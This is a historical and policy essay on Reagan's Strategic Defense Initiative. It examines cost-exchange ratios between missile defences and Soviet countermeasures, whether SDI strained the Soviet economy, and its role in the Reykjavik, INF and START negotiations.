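Suppose the United States spends $10 million on extra interceptors and the Soviet Union can cancel them for $2 million. The ratio of Soviet to American spending is 0.2, which favors the Soviet Union. A ratio above 1 would favor the United States. Some papers divide American spending by Soviet spending, so this report inverts their figures to match.

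### Nitze's test

Paul Nitze, Reagan's senior arms control adviser, made the ratio American policy in a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech, he wanted ten years of deep cuts in offensive weapons, then a transition in which defences would play a growing part. A defence would be deployed only if it was feasible, survivable and "cost-effective at the margin", according to Arms Control Wonk (2010), a blog on nuclear policy.

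A survivable defence keeps working after the other side attacks it. A defence is cost-effective at the margin if one more unit of it costs less than the cheapest way of beating that unit, so that the ratio of the rival's cost to the defender's is above 1. If beating each new unit is cheaper than buying it, a determined rival will keep beating them, and the arms race will grow without making the defender any safer.

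The words "at the margin" favour the defender. Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller, physicists who argued for strategic defence, read them as excluding the cost of research and of the first deployment. On that reading, a shield could cost $100 billion to set up and still pass the test, as long as each later step cost the Soviet Union more than the United States.

The Pentagon office in charge of SDI accepted Nitze's conditions but loosened the last one, which concerned cost. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a study Congress requested from its technical advisers, the office promised defences that could maintain their capabilities "more easily" than an enemy could counter them. A defence that was easier but more expensive to improve than to defeat might meet that wording and fail Nitze's.

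### An example with invented prices

Interceptors in low orbit keep circling the Earth, so at any moment most of them are out of range of the Soviet missile fields. If one in ten is in range, the United States must put ten more in orbit to have one more in range, and the Soviet Union can offset all ten by adding one missile.

The prices that follow are invented. A missile costs $25 million. An interceptor costs $2 million to build and $3 million to launch, so ten cost $50 million and the ratio is 25 ÷ 50, or 0.5. More generally:

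ratio = *f* × (*M* + *nd*) ÷ [(1 + *n*) × (*b* + *l*)]

Here *f* is the fraction of interceptors in range, *M* the price of a missile, *n* the number of decoys it carries, *d* the price of a decoy, and *b* and *l* the costs of building and launching an interceptor.

| Case | Interceptors the US must add | Their cost | Soviet cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prices | 10 | $50m | $25m | 0.5 |
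| Launch cost falls to $0.5m each | 10 | $25m | $25m | 1.0 |
| Cheap launch, but the missile carries four decoys at $0.25m each | 50 | $125m | $26m | 0.2 |
| Cheap launch, no decoys, but only one interceptor in 100 is in range | 100 | $250m | $25m | 0.1 |

The decoy case assumes a missile that carries one warhead and four decoys, and interceptors that strike in mid-flight and cannot distinguish the decoys from the warhead. The defense has to shoot at five objects instead of one, and the four decoys cost the Soviet Union only $1 million in total.

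Cheaper launches help the defender only up to a point. Even if launching were free, ten interceptors would still cost $20 million to build, so the ratio could not rise above 1.25 in the simplest case. When a Pentagon official put the price of a layer of orbiting interceptors at $20 billion, Grego replied that he had counted only the launches (*No, Space-Based Missile Defense Will Not Cost Only $20 Billion*, 2018). President Trump's Golden Dome programme revives the idea of orbiting interceptors that hit missiles in their boost phase (FPRI, *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, 2026).

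### Prices from a weapons laboratory

*ASATs vs. Brilliant Pebbles* (Speed, 1990), from the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, is one of the most careful public calculations. It examined the design that SDI's planners then favoured, thousands of small satellites that each carried one interceptor. Speed assumed that the satellites and the Soviet weapons sent against them would all work, and he priced the Soviet weapons at what similar American ones cost, because prices in a planned economy meant little.

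The satellite's inventor expected each one to cost $1.1 million to $1.4 million to make. Launching 100 pounds into the right orbit would add about $670,000, so Speed used $2 million. This figure favoured the defence, because the official budget allowed $12 billion for 4,614 satellites and $5.3 billion to launch them, or about $3.7 million each.

Simply building more missiles would not have been an obvious bargain for the Soviet Union. Speed estimated that only 1 or 2% of the satellites would be in range to hit a missile in its boost phase. At 1%, the United States would need 100 more satellites, costing $200 million, for each new missile. The missile would cost $50 million to $100 million, or 0.25 to 0.5 times as much as the satellites. But some interceptors that arrived too late for the boost phase could still hit the small stage that releases the warheads one by one. Counting those, perhaps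 10% of the satellites would be useful. The United States would then need only ten more for each missile, and the missile would cost 2.5 to 5 times as much as the satellites. Speed discounted these late hits because the stage would already have released several warheads.

Shooting at the satellites was far cheaper than deploying them. An interceptor has to reach orbital speed, while a weapon fired from the ground only has to reach its path. Speed estimated that sending a given weight straight up to 500 kilometres takes a rocket about one-seventh the size of one that puts it into orbit. The weapon could also weigh a third as much as the satellite, giving it a launch-cost advantage of about 21 to 1. He estimated that a small non-nuclear weapon would cost $250,000, then doubled that to allow for error.

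To clear a path for a nuclear attack, the Soviet Union would need to destroy only the satellites overhead, or one in every ten. Destroying one would cost $500,000, while ten satellites would cost the United States a total of $20 million, so the ratio of Soviet to American costs would be 0.025. To wear the whole system down over months, the Soviet Union would have to destroy all ten, and the ratio would be 0.25.

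Speed then tested ways of protecting the satellites, and decoys came closest to working. If a satellite released 30 decoys when it detected an attack, and Soviet sensors could not tell it from the decoys, the attacker would have to fire at all 31 objects, at a cost of $15.5 million. In a war of attrition, that is far more than the $2 million satellite is worth, but in an all-out attack it is less than the $20 million the Americans must spend to keep one satellite overhead, even if the decoys were free. Speed concluded that neither decoys, manoeuvring nor defensive rockets gave the defender a clear economic advantage.

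However, the ratio leaves out the risk that shooting down American satellites in peacetime might start a war. Speed acknowledged this risk but thought Moscow might still accept it if Soviet leaders believed the satellites were there to disarm their country.

### Why the other countermeasures were cheap

*Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), an earlier study by the Office of Technology Assessment, examines the remaining countermeasures and what each would cost the attacker. Its analysts contrasted missile defence with landing on the Moon and splitting the atom: "The moon and the nucleus did not hide, run away, or shoot back."

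A faster-burning booster would give a satellite's laser less time to destroy it. The SS-18 burned for about 300 seconds and finished at an altitude of 400 kilometres, so a laser that needed one second per missile could in principle destroy 300. If the missiles burned out in 50 seconds, the same laser could destroy only 50, and the United States would need up to six times as many satellites. The missiles would also finish burning inside the atmosphere, which particle beams and perhaps X-ray lasers could not penetrate. The attacker would have to design a new motor and accept a somewhat smaller payload. The missiles would still be vulnerable for a while after burnout, because they could not usefully release light decoys until they were above the atmosphere.

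A laser needs more energy to destroy a missile that spins or has a protective coating. If the laser can switch targets quickly, doubling the energy needed to destroy each missile has the same effect as doubling the number of missiles, and coatings are much cheaper than missiles. But coatings add weight, and spinning doesn't protect a missile against a laser that delivers its energy in a single short pulse.

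The Soviet plan to put eight second stages on one SS-18 followed the same reasoning, because it multiplied the defense's targets without adding a first stage, a silo or a crew. The designers considered five to ten second stages for the smaller SS-24. Podvig reports that they expected a much better chance of getting through the defense.

Balloons can serve as decoys because in space they travel as fast as warheads. The attacker can release ten to a hundred aluminium-coated balloons for each warhead, and hide the warhead inside another balloon so that it looks like a decoy. Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's research chief, said that any defence could be defeated with "decoys, decoys, decoys, decoys". The defence can try to tell warheads from decoys by watching how the missile recoils as it releases each object, or by pushing on the objects with a laser. A decoy that can pass several such tests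 has to be heavier, so the missile can carry fewer warheads. Light decoys also burn up on re-entry, so they do not help against the last layer of the defence.

Some Soviet missiles already had room for more warheads. The SS-18 had been tested with ten but could probably carry at least 18. Against a shield that stopped half the warheads after their release, doubling the number on each missile would restore the old level of damage to cities quite cheaply. Adding warheads would help much less against weapons that hit the missile before the warheads separated.

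The analysts warned against the "fallacy of the last move", judging a weapon as if the other side would never respond to it. SDI's supporters did this by ignoring countermeasures, and its critics did it by assuming that countermeasures would always win. The analysts still wanted the defence to have answers to the obvious countermeasures, such as extra warheads, decoys and attacks on satellites, before anyone decided to deploy it.

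### What the Soviet scientists concluded

Evgeny Velikhov led two Soviet assessments: the secret commission that expected no prototype beam weapons before about 2000, and a public study by the Committee of Soviet Scientists. He edited the public study with Roald Sagdeev, the director of the Space Research Institute, and Andrei Kokoshin. Drafts circulated in Moscow in 1983, and a book, *Weaponry in Space*, followed in 1986. Podvig thinks the secret and public conclusions were almost certainly very close. The internal reports also recommended more research on beam weapons, which may have helped the arms industry win approval for its own version of SDI.

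The public group worked closely with American scientists. In the article collection *Space Weapons*, Velikhov essentially agreed with the analysis by the Americans Richard Garwin and John Pike. Agreement between Soviet and American scientists about SDI was therefore not independent confirmation. But anyone could check the physics, and Speed and the Office of Technology Assessment, who had no reason to help Moscow, found many of the same weaknesses.

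The cost estimates that Soviet speakers gave in public are harder to believe. In January 1985 the *Washington Post* quoted a Soviet source as saying that an efficient set of countermeasures would cost 1 to 2% as much as SDI. That December, the *Los Angeles Times* reported, Velikhov told reporters that the Soviet responses would be twice as "cost-effective" as SDI. If he meant that they would cost half as much, the two figures differ by a factor of at least 25.

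An estimate that Soviet officials made for their own use deserves more weight. It put the cost of Kontseptsiya-R, the programme of anti-satellite weapons, at about 5% of the cost of D-20, the Soviet package of ground-based missile defences, and less than 1% of the cost of SK-1000, the package of space weapons. The comparison with SK-1000 means little, because that package also covered most Soviet spacecraft. The comparison with D-20 is better, but it is between two Soviet programmes, at a stage when most of the work was research. Podvig (2013) wrote more broadly that countermeasures would have cost no more than 5% of the Soviet equivalent of SDI, but the note in his later article supports that figure only for the anti-satellite programme.

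### What American analysts thought it would cost

In November 1987 American intelligence analysts priced the main Soviet options. The CIA's *Soviet SDI Response Options* (1987) gives what the Soviet Union could buy over about ten years with its existing factories, in 1982 roubles:

| Soviet response | What it would buy | Cost in billions of roubles |
|---|---|---|
| Overwhelm the shield | Long-range missiles carrying about 11,500 warheads | 73 |
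| Fly under it | 320 bombers, 7,700 cruise missiles and tanker aircraft | 33 |
| Shoot satellites with converted SS-20 missiles | 200 missiles and their radars | 3 |
| Shoot satellites with interceptors like those around Moscow | 700 to 1,200 interceptors and their radars | 16 to 25 |
| Plant mines in space | 60 satellites with small nuclear warheads | 6 |
| Build a national missile defence on the ground | 3,200 interceptors and their radars | 50 |

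The first two prices include weapons that Moscow would have bought anyway. The extra cost is about half of the 73 billion for missiles and about 19 billion of the 33 billion for bombers. The Soviet Union gave up the cheapest option the following month, when it signed a treaty agreeing to destroy its SS-20s.

The analysts did not judge whether any of these forces would defeat SDI, so we cannot calculate a cost-exchange ratio from the table. They thought a limited mixture would have only a modest effect on Soviet defence spending and the economy. A broad response that combined countermeasures with a national defence would need "unprecedented expenditures" and would compete for microelectronics with Gorbachev's plan to modernise industry. They concluded that Soviet boasts of a quick and cheap answer probably understated the trade-offs of anything beyond a quite limited response.

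Lambeth and Lewis similarly estimated that offsetting a network of orbiting interceptors would cost the Soviet Union about $12 billion over two decades, nearly as much as re-equipping its fighter force with the MiG-29. Copying the network could cost ten times as much or more. The first phase of SDI was priced at about $55 billion in 1990, so the ratio of the cost of countering to the cost of building would be near 0.2. This is a rough comparison because the two estimates concern different designs.

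The Office of Technology Assessment was more cautious than either the Soviet scientists or SDI's managers. Its 1988 study found that an early system might stop anywhere from a few warheads to "a modest fraction" of a full Soviet attack. It judged that the Soviet Union could build the necessary decoys and could have fast nuclear anti-satellite weapons by the mid-1990s. SDI officials replied that better protection for the satellites would counter the threat. Outsiders could not weigh the evidence because the Pentagon would not clear the study's three chapters on countermeasures and survival for publication.

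The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, defended SDI on cost. Its *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* argues that costs change as technology and doctrine change, and predicts that most countermeasures would cost more and work less well than critics supposed. That is a fair warning about any fixed cost ratio, and the CIA's figures support it on missile-building. It is much less persuasive about attacks on satellites, where Speed's ratio of 0.025 would still favour the attacker after a tenfold correction in the defender's favour.

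### Did SDI bankrupt the Soviet Union?

A countermeasure can cost less than the defence it defeats and still strain the poorer side, because the same spending takes a larger share of a smaller economy. If the Soviet economy was half the size of the American one, a countermeasure costing half as much as the defence would take the same share of national income from both. The Office of Technology Assessment's 1985 study raised the possibility that a defence might count as a success if it provoked the Soviets into spending heavily. A popular account of the end of the Cold War holds that this happened. Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, summarises it as a strategy to bankrupt Moscow in which Reagan's missile defence was the last straw.

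Testing the claim requires an estimate of Soviet military spending, and nobody had a reliable figure. The published Soviet budget hid most of the spending. CIA analysts counted the troops and weapons they could detect and estimated what each would cost in roubles. In 1976 they roughly doubled their estimate of the military share of the economy, from 6–8% to 11–13%, mainly because they had decided that Soviet arms factories were less efficient than they had thought. In 1983 they revised the trend, concluding that spending had grown by about 2% a year since 1976 rather than 4 or 5%. By the mid-1980s they put the military share at 15 to 17%. *Soviet Defense Spending* (1998), by Noel Firth and James Noren, who worked on the estimates, traces these revisions.

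An estimate that can double without any change in the forces it describes cannot show whether one research programme added half a per cent. The useful evidence is what the Soviet Union built. Podvig finds it unlikely that the response to SDI measurably increased the strain on the economy. The expensive projects predated SDI, and the others that went beyond paper plans were among the cheapest. In 1987 the CIA reported that it knew of no major new weapons purchases in response to SDI.

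The CIA received a report that Soviet funds for "space defense" research rose fivefold in 1984 while total spending on science and technology stayed the same. If the report was accurate, some Soviet laboratories lost what others gained. Those losses could do harm over time, but they were far from enough to bankrupt the country. Nikolai Mikhailov, the missile defence chief who thought copying SDI helped to bring the country down, may have had such losses in mind.

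A Soviet planner trying to keep up with the whole American build-up would also have had much more to worry about than SDI. In February 1985 David Stockman, Reagan's budget director, showed Secretary of State George Shultz that large strategic programmes such as SDI accounted for none of the planned growth in the defence budget, according to a note by Shultz's deputy that the State Department later published. The growth was in conventional forces, especially in keeping them supplied and ready to fight.

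The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth make a stronger economic argument that does not depend on SDI. They argue that the Soviet Union retreated from the Cold War largely because its economy was falling behind its rivals' while carrying a much heavier military burden. It was also cut off from the international production networks that were making Western firms more inventive. On this view, Gorbachev's colleagues may have disliked his concessions, but they had no affordable alternative to offer. The timing fits this account, since by 1987 the CIA was describing two decades of declining Soviet growth, and Lambeth and Lewis dated a marked fall in productivity from 1976, seven years before Reagan's speech.

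Podvig's evidence is compatible with this argument. The Soviet economy could have been in serious trouble, and its leaders could have wanted relief from military spending, without SDI having caused either. If Brooks and Wohlforth are right, Moscow would probably have sought that relief even if Reagan had never proposed missile defence.

SDI could still have mattered through the costs Soviet leaders expected rather than their actual spending. Copying it would have been ruinous if Lambeth and Lewis were right about the price, and in 1985 the arms industry was proposing to lay the groundwork for a copy. Podvig found that the efficiency of military spending became a prominent subject in the party's defence industry department only in 1988, after the main decisions on SDI. But that department represented the people who received the money, so it was unlikely to complain about the cost. Members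 of the Politburo could have worried about it earlier.

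## Did SDI bring Soviet concessions?

A government that fears the cost of an arms race can avoid that cost by agreeing to limits. If SDI pushed Soviet leaders toward such an agreement, their positions in the arms talks should have moved toward what Washington wanted after March 1983.

The Soviet Union could make two kinds of concessions. It could offer to give up more of its own missiles, which was a real gain for the United States, or it could drop its demand that the United States limit SDI. Writers who credit SDI with winning concessions often count both, but the second is odd to count because the Soviets would have had much less to demand without SDI.

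### From the walkout to Geneva

In 1983 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating separately about strategic (long-range) weapons and about intermediate-range missiles, which can cross Europe but not an ocean. The Soviet delegates walked out in November because the first new American intermediate-range missiles had arrived in Western Europe, not because of SDI.

A year later Moscow agreed to return to arms talks. Some accounts give SDI the credit, since Soviet diplomats had insisted that the new talks cover weapons in space. Podvig thinks SDI more likely made the return harder. In the summer of 1984 Moscow proposed talks on space weapons. Washington accepted in July but wanted to discuss offensive missiles too, and Moscow refused. The compromise of November 1984 set up parallel talks on space weapons, strategic weapons and intermediate-range missiles. Moscow still held that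 neither side could cut missiles until both had limited defences. At a General Staff meeting that October, someone proposed that if the missile talks finished first, neither country should carry out the agreement until the space talks had finished too.

Podvig argues that if stopping SDI had been Moscow's main aim, it would have offered something in return, such as fewer strategic missiles or a softer line on missiles in Europe. Its positions stayed much as they had been in 1983. This is a fair test, but SDI could still have had a weaker effect. Moscow returned to arms talks while the American missiles that had prompted its walkout were still arriving, and the chance to argue about SDI may have helped it hide that it was backing down.

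The Soviet position on missiles shifted in 1985. Gorbachev became general secretary in March, and in November he met Reagan in Geneva, where their joint statement endorsed the principle of halving strategic weapons. Gorbachev made the cuts conditional on both countries banning "space-strike weapons". In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. Many American officials dismissed the proposal as propaganda, but Reagan welcomed it, according to the National Security Archive (2016), a research group in Washington that publishes declassified documents.

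The dates alone cannot show whether SDI or the change of Soviet leader led to a new offer. The Soviet Union made no new offer during two years of SDI under Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, but made one within eight months of Gorbachev taking power, which counts against crediting SDI. However, SDI existed mostly on paper until 1985, so its pressure began at nearly the same time as Gorbachev's leadership.

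### What Gorbachev took to Reykjavik

Gorbachev had the idea for the Reykjavik meeting in August 1986, when the Geneva talks were getting nowhere. In *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik*, the historian David Holloway published four of Kataev's papers on the preparations and compared them with the notes of Anatoly Chernyaev, Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, had drafted a position with two senior diplomats. Chernyaev complained that it would not stun Reagan and wanted Gorbachev to lead with deep cuts in strategic weapons instead of nuclear tests and space. Gorbachev rejected the draft and took most of Chernyaev's advice.

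Gorbachev's reasons for making concessions, as Chernyaev wrote them down, are the best single piece of evidence for American pressure. Gorbachev said that if the Soviet Union would not retreat on particular questions, even very important ones, it would lose what mattered most and end up in an arms race "beyond our strength". It would lose that race, which was "already at the limit of our possibilities".

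Holloway places these words at a Politburo meeting. Savranskaya and Blanton (2006), in *The Reykjavik File*, list two possible occasions, a 4 October session with the group preparing for the summit and an 8 October Politburo session. The 4 October session fits better because the paper that adopted Gorbachev's changes is dated 5 October. He may have made the point twice, since in a version of the 8 October discussion that *Der Spiegel* published and National Review reposted, he says, "If they force a second arms race on us, we will be finished."

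He said this in private to people who knew the state of the economy, hoping to win their consent to concessions. Some were reluctant, and Viktor Chebrikov, the head of the KGB, warned him against even using the word "concessions" with the Americans. Gorbachev did not name SDI in these lines, but any new stage of the arms race in 1986 would have included it.

The position that went to Reykjavik gave up a good deal on missiles and nothing on testing in space:

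| Issue | Earlier Soviet position | Position for Reykjavik |
|---|---|---|
| Promise not to leave the ABM Treaty | 15 years | 10 years, then 3 to 5 years of talks |
| Intermediate-range missiles in Europe | None, if Britain and France do not add to theirs | None, whatever Britain and France do |
| Soviet intermediate-range missiles in Asia | Freeze at the current number, 486 warheads on SS-20s | As a last resort, cut to 100 warheads |
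| Heavy strategic missiles | Each side chooses its own mix within a total | Included in the 50% cut |
| Tests of space-based defences | Only in laboratories | Only in laboratories |

Soviet staff had advised against the offer on Europe. They calculated that if Soviet missiles there were removed and British and French ones were not limited, NATO would have twice as many medium-range nuclear weapons in Europe by 1995. They preferred to keep 100 warheads on each side, but Gorbachev overrode them.

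The officials who wrote the background paper were calmer about SDI than he was. They put the Soviet Union four or five years behind in research on space-based defences but expected no full deployment before 2010. They thought a layered American shield might in theory stop 99% of warheads by 2010 to 2020. That figure is alarming for a country that has to retaliate with whatever survives a first strike, because only six of 600 warheads would get through.

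These Soviet officials wanted a long commitment to the ABM Treaty because it would delay the American shield and "gain time to conduct analogous work in our own country", as well as time to develop countermeasures. They wanted limits partly because they had not given up on catching up, whereas the argument for a commanding lead assumes that a rival accepts limits because it has given up.

### Laboratory or goodbye

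The Americans expected little from Reykjavik. State Department officials thought the best result would be a compromise on ballistic-missile warheads, somewhere between the American figure of 5,500 and the Soviet figure of 6,400. A Soviet specialist on the White House staff predicted that Reagan would have to "smoke" Gorbachev out. Instead, Gorbachev proposed his cuts at the first session, on 11 October. Reagan called them "very encouraging", according to the State Department, but objected that promising defences might need tests that Gorbachev would not allow.

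By the next afternoon each leader had said he was willing to eliminate all nuclear weapons, but they could not agree on Gorbachev's demand that SDI testing be confined to the laboratory. Ken Adelman, who ran the US arms control agency, counted twenty repetitions of that demand on the Sunday afternoon alone. Reagan repeatedly compared SDI to the gas masks that countries kept after they banned poison gas, until Gorbachev protested that he had heard about them ten times.

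Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, knew how little the programme had achieved, and in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* he wonders why Gorbachev let such a prize go. He suspects that Soviet military advisers, perhaps misled by American disinformation, gave Gorbachev wild claims. Some of the claims he quotes come from the background paper that Holloway published, which is more sober when read in full. It describes letting only 0.1% of missiles through as an American goal, and adds that nobody could judge the prospects before the mid-1990s.

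Gorbachev's instructions explain more. They allowed research in the laboratory but banned tests outside it, and Holloway thinks he probably could not go beyond them. Soviet staff had also told him that a ban on tests mattered more than a ten-year ban on deployment. The United States could not build a full shield within a decade anyway, so it would give up almost nothing by promising not to deploy one. The staff reasoned that only a ban on tests would slow the Americans down.

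The two sides also lacked a credible assurance, which coercion needs to end in a deal. Reagan offered to share SDI technology once it worked. Gorbachev answered that the United States would not even share milking machines. The American proposal would have had the Soviet Union scrap its missiles while the United States went on testing a shield. During the all-night session of experts, Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet adviser on American affairs, told Nitze that the proposal required "an exceptional level of trust" and that Moscow could not accept it.

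SDI may well have led Moscow to offer more at Reykjavik than it otherwise would have. Shultz thought so, and advised Reagan to give the Russians "the sleeves from our vest", a concession of little substance, while letting them think they had won a major one. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, also thought the programme was best used for bargaining. But Reagan refused to trade it away, and Gorbachev withdrew his entire offer.

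### Untying the package

Two days later the Politburo met to hear what had happened. According to the minutes, in the National Security Archive's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU*, Gorbachev spoke differently than he had in early October. He said it was an error to think that the United States could exhaust the Soviet Union through an arms race, and that the Americans had wrongly supposed Soviet difficulties at home would force him to accept their terms. Yegor Ligachev, one of the most powerful men in the party, insisted that the Soviet offers did not come from American pressure.

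These remarks warrant about as much skepticism as the earlier ones. Early in the month Gorbachev had reason to stress Soviet weakness because he needed his colleagues to accept concessions. On 14 October he had to explain why he had come home with nothing, which gave him reason to stress Soviet strength. He probably believed some of what he said each time.

Those at the meeting agreed to keep every Soviet proposal tied together, so that Washington could get missile cuts only by accepting limits on SDI. "We do not need any cheap tricks, only the package," Gorbachev said. Ligachev admitted that he had first considered a separate deal on the missiles in Europe, since they were a particular danger, but had decided that "Europe would slip away". The package was useful for propaganda because it let Moscow tell West Europeans that SDI was the only obstacle to removing these missiles from Europe.

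Moscow had only recently linked intermediate-range missiles to space and strategic arms. Before Reykjavik, Chebrikov, the defence minister and four other senior officials submitted a paper saying that the two sides could settle intermediate-range missiles "without connection to the problems of space and of strategic arms". *Milestones*, a short official American history of the period, describes the Soviet demand for linkage as a return to an old theme. So when Moscow dropped the linkage in 1987, it was partly reversing a position it had taken the previous October.

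The Soviet line on SDI softened first. On 30 October 1986 the Politburo discussed allowing tests in the air and on the ground, but not in space. Andrei Gromyko, the long-serving former foreign minister, considered this a serious concession. Savranskaya and Blanton conclude that Gorbachev had by then "largely accepted" Reagan's terms for SDI research, but this overstates the change, since the Soviet position still ruled out tests in orbit. Shultz refused to discuss the new proposals when he met Eduard Shevardnadze, Gromyko's successor, in November.

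In the first week of February 1987, a group from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy institute, visited Moscow. It included the former secretaries of state Henry Kissinger and Cyrus Vance. The group met Akhromeyev, who defended the package. Its members told him that the talks would make no progress until the two sides negotiated each issue separately (National Security Archive, 2019).

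Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and then spent almost seven years in internal exile as a dissident, made the same case from the Soviet side that month. At an international forum in Moscow he called SDI a "Maginot line in space", after the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. He argued that the attacker would always find a cheaper way past it. The Soviet Union therefore did not need an American promise not to build SDI. It could cut its missiles at once and settle SDI later, whereas the package held up valuable cuts to stop something that would not work.

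The best objection to Sakharov is that cutting missiles would make SDI more effective, because a leaky defence matters more against a smaller force. The background paper for Reykjavik warned that if the Soviet Union reduced its forces while SDI went ahead, it would help the Americans towards a decisive advantage. Sakharov's case therefore depended on countermeasures staying cheap as the missile force shrank. This objection is weaker for intermediate-range missiles, which could not reach the continental United States and so would not have had to get through SDI.

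On 25 February Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest allies in the leadership, sent him a long memorandum that the Archive calls the most powerful argument for delinking. Yakovlev wrote that the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, had weakened Reagan, and that less than two years remained to reach any agreement with him. He added that the Soviet Union was about to resume nuclear tests, which would look bad in Europe, and that a dramatic offer would repair the damage. He did not base his case on Soviet security or SDI.

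The Politburo agreed the next day, hours after the first test. Gromyko made the proposal, probably by arrangement. An excerpt from the minutes, also from the National Security Archive, records a complaint that while the talks stalled, the Americans would "win time for developing their SDI", so SDI was raised as a reason to stop waiting. Ligachev, who had changed sides, said, "We will win right now, and our defense will not be weaker as a ...". On 28 February Gorbachev announced the decision through the Soviet news agency.

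Podvig argues that countermeasures gave Soviet leaders the confidence to delink. The dates only partly support this. Officials had sketched the measures by January 1987, but the leadership did not approve the main programme until that August, more than five months after delinking. But Velikhov's scientists had been saying since 1983 that SDI could be beaten. Their judgement probably made delinking acceptable, because a Politburo that believed in the shield would have been slower to drop its conditions. However, Yakovlev's calendar, not the scientists' judgement, explains why Moscow delinked in February 1987 rather than a year earlier.

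### Two treaties

Once SDI was no longer an obstacle to a deal, the Soviet concessions on intermediate-range missiles got larger. When Shultz came to Moscow in April, Gorbachev agreed to include shorter-range missiles, eventually including the Oka, a new and highly mobile weapon that the Soviets said had a range of only 400 kilometres. He also accepted inspections more intrusive than the Americans were ready for, and in July he gave up the missiles in Asia.

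Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty, and the United States destroyed 846. Two weeks before the signing, Robert Gates, the deputy director of the CIA, had predicted that Gorbachev would accept only reductions that protected existing Soviet advantages.

If any weapon led the Soviets to accept these terms, it was more likely the American missiles in Europe than SDI. The Soviet military supported the treaty because it removed those missiles, though many officers resented losing the Oka missile.

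Edward Rowny, who advised Reagan on arms control, recalls that Soviet negotiators tried again in the autumn to tie progress on the treaty to American concessions on the ABM Treaty and SDI. In late October, five weeks before the summit, 36 issues were still open.

Podvig writes that the Soviet Union "effectively dropped the issue" of missile defence at a summit in Washington in September 1987. The date is probably a mistake for December, when the leaders met there from the 8th to the 10th. Shevardnadze came to Washington in mid-September and reached an agreement in principle on the INF Treaty, but there was no summit that month.

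By December 1987, Moscow had dropped limits on SDI as a condition for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but not for one on strategic weapons. In the Archive's record of that month's Washington summit, Akhromeyev told Nitze on the first day that cuts in strategic weapons still depended on compliance with the ABM Treaty. The next day Frank Carlucci, the defence secretary, told Akhromeyev that the Senate would never ratify a strategic treaty that seemed to undermine SDI. Akhromeyev replied that SDI might not work and that the Soviet Union could answer it asymmetrically. The two sides agreed on wording about the ABM Treaty that let the strategic talks continue without settling what the treaty allowed.

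Moscow separated arms cuts from SDI a second time in September 1989, when Shevardnadze told James Baker, Shultz's successor, that it would complete the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) without an agreement on space and defence. Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed START on 31 July 1991, but the Soviet government formally stated that it might withdraw if the United States broke the ABM Treaty. START's central limits were 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads on each side, under the treaty's counting rules. Reagan and Gorbachev had discussed the same limits at Reykjavik.

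Gorbachev probably didn't make his cuts to stop SDI, since he made them without ever getting the ban he wanted on tests in space. He seems to have wanted the cuts to reduce the danger of war and the burden of the arms race. Podvig argues that Moscow never considered trading its strategic forces for limits on SDI, and saw SDI as an obstacle to reductions it already wanted. "Never" may be too strong for October 1986, when such cuts were explicitly tied to limits on SDI, but the later record fits his view.

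### What Soviet officials said afterwards

Some Soviet insiders have given SDI a great deal of credit. Alexander Bessmertnykh, a senior diplomat in the 1980s and foreign minister for part of 1991, told a 1993 Princeton conference of former officials that programmes like SDI had hastened the Soviet decline and that the prospect of such a race had horrified Gorbachev. Genrikh Trofimenko, a leading specialist at Moscow's institute for the study of the United States and Canada, said SDI did more than any other single act to convince Gorbachev that he could not win.

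Others disagree. Velikhov, in an interview the same year, called the idea that SDI brought down the Soviet Union "a kind of a historic injustice". Roald Sagdeev, who had worked with him on the public study of SDI, called it "nonsense". Vitaly Shlykov, formerly of Soviet military intelligence, said that nobody had even considered a practical response.

The programmes of 1985 and 1987 prove Shlykov wrong. Velikhov's memory is not reliable either. His memoirs say that Soviet negotiators and military experts were convinced the Americans would deploy weapons in space by 1990, but the background paper for Reykjavik put the earliest deployment towards 2000. Both scientists had also told their government that SDI would not work, which gave them a reason to remember it as unimportant. Bessmertnykh belonged to a ministry that wanted the agreements and could defend them more easily if the Soviet Union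 had had no choice.

Oleg Baklanov, who ran the Soviet space industry and later the whole defence sector, had a third explanation. He thought SDI was a bluff, and that Gorbachev used exaggerated ideas of what it could do as "a pretext for getting us to surrender". Baklanov despised Gorbachev and joined the coup against him in August 1991, so he had reason to portray him badly. Still, his account fits the events of early October 1986 fairly well. Gorbachev wanted deep cuts, his military advisers had drafted timid proposals, and he got his way by warning of an arms race that the country would lose. If Baklanov was even partly right, SDI helped to produce concessions by giving a leader who already wanted them an argument to use on his colleagues, and it would have had little effect on a leader who did not want them.

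### Three readings of the record

John Lewis Gaddis, the Yale historian of the Cold War, gives SDI the largest role. Yonas quotes him suggesting that it may have done the most to promote reform inside the Soviet Union and "may well have pushed them over the edge". Podvig thinks SDI harmed the talks and calls it an impediment to disarmament. He lists the former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff and the political scientist Celeste Wallander among those who treat SDI as secondary. They hold that American policy influenced events in the Soviet Union but did not cause them, and that the main causes were internal. The economic argument of Brooks and Wohlforth also gives SDI a small role.

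Soviet and American documents settle some of this. They rule out a trade of missiles for SDI, because the United States never gave up the programme. They also show that Podvig is right about the INF Treaty, at least for a few months. In October 1986 Gorbachev offered to remove the missiles from Europe, but he tied the offer to SDI, which held it up until the end of February 1987.

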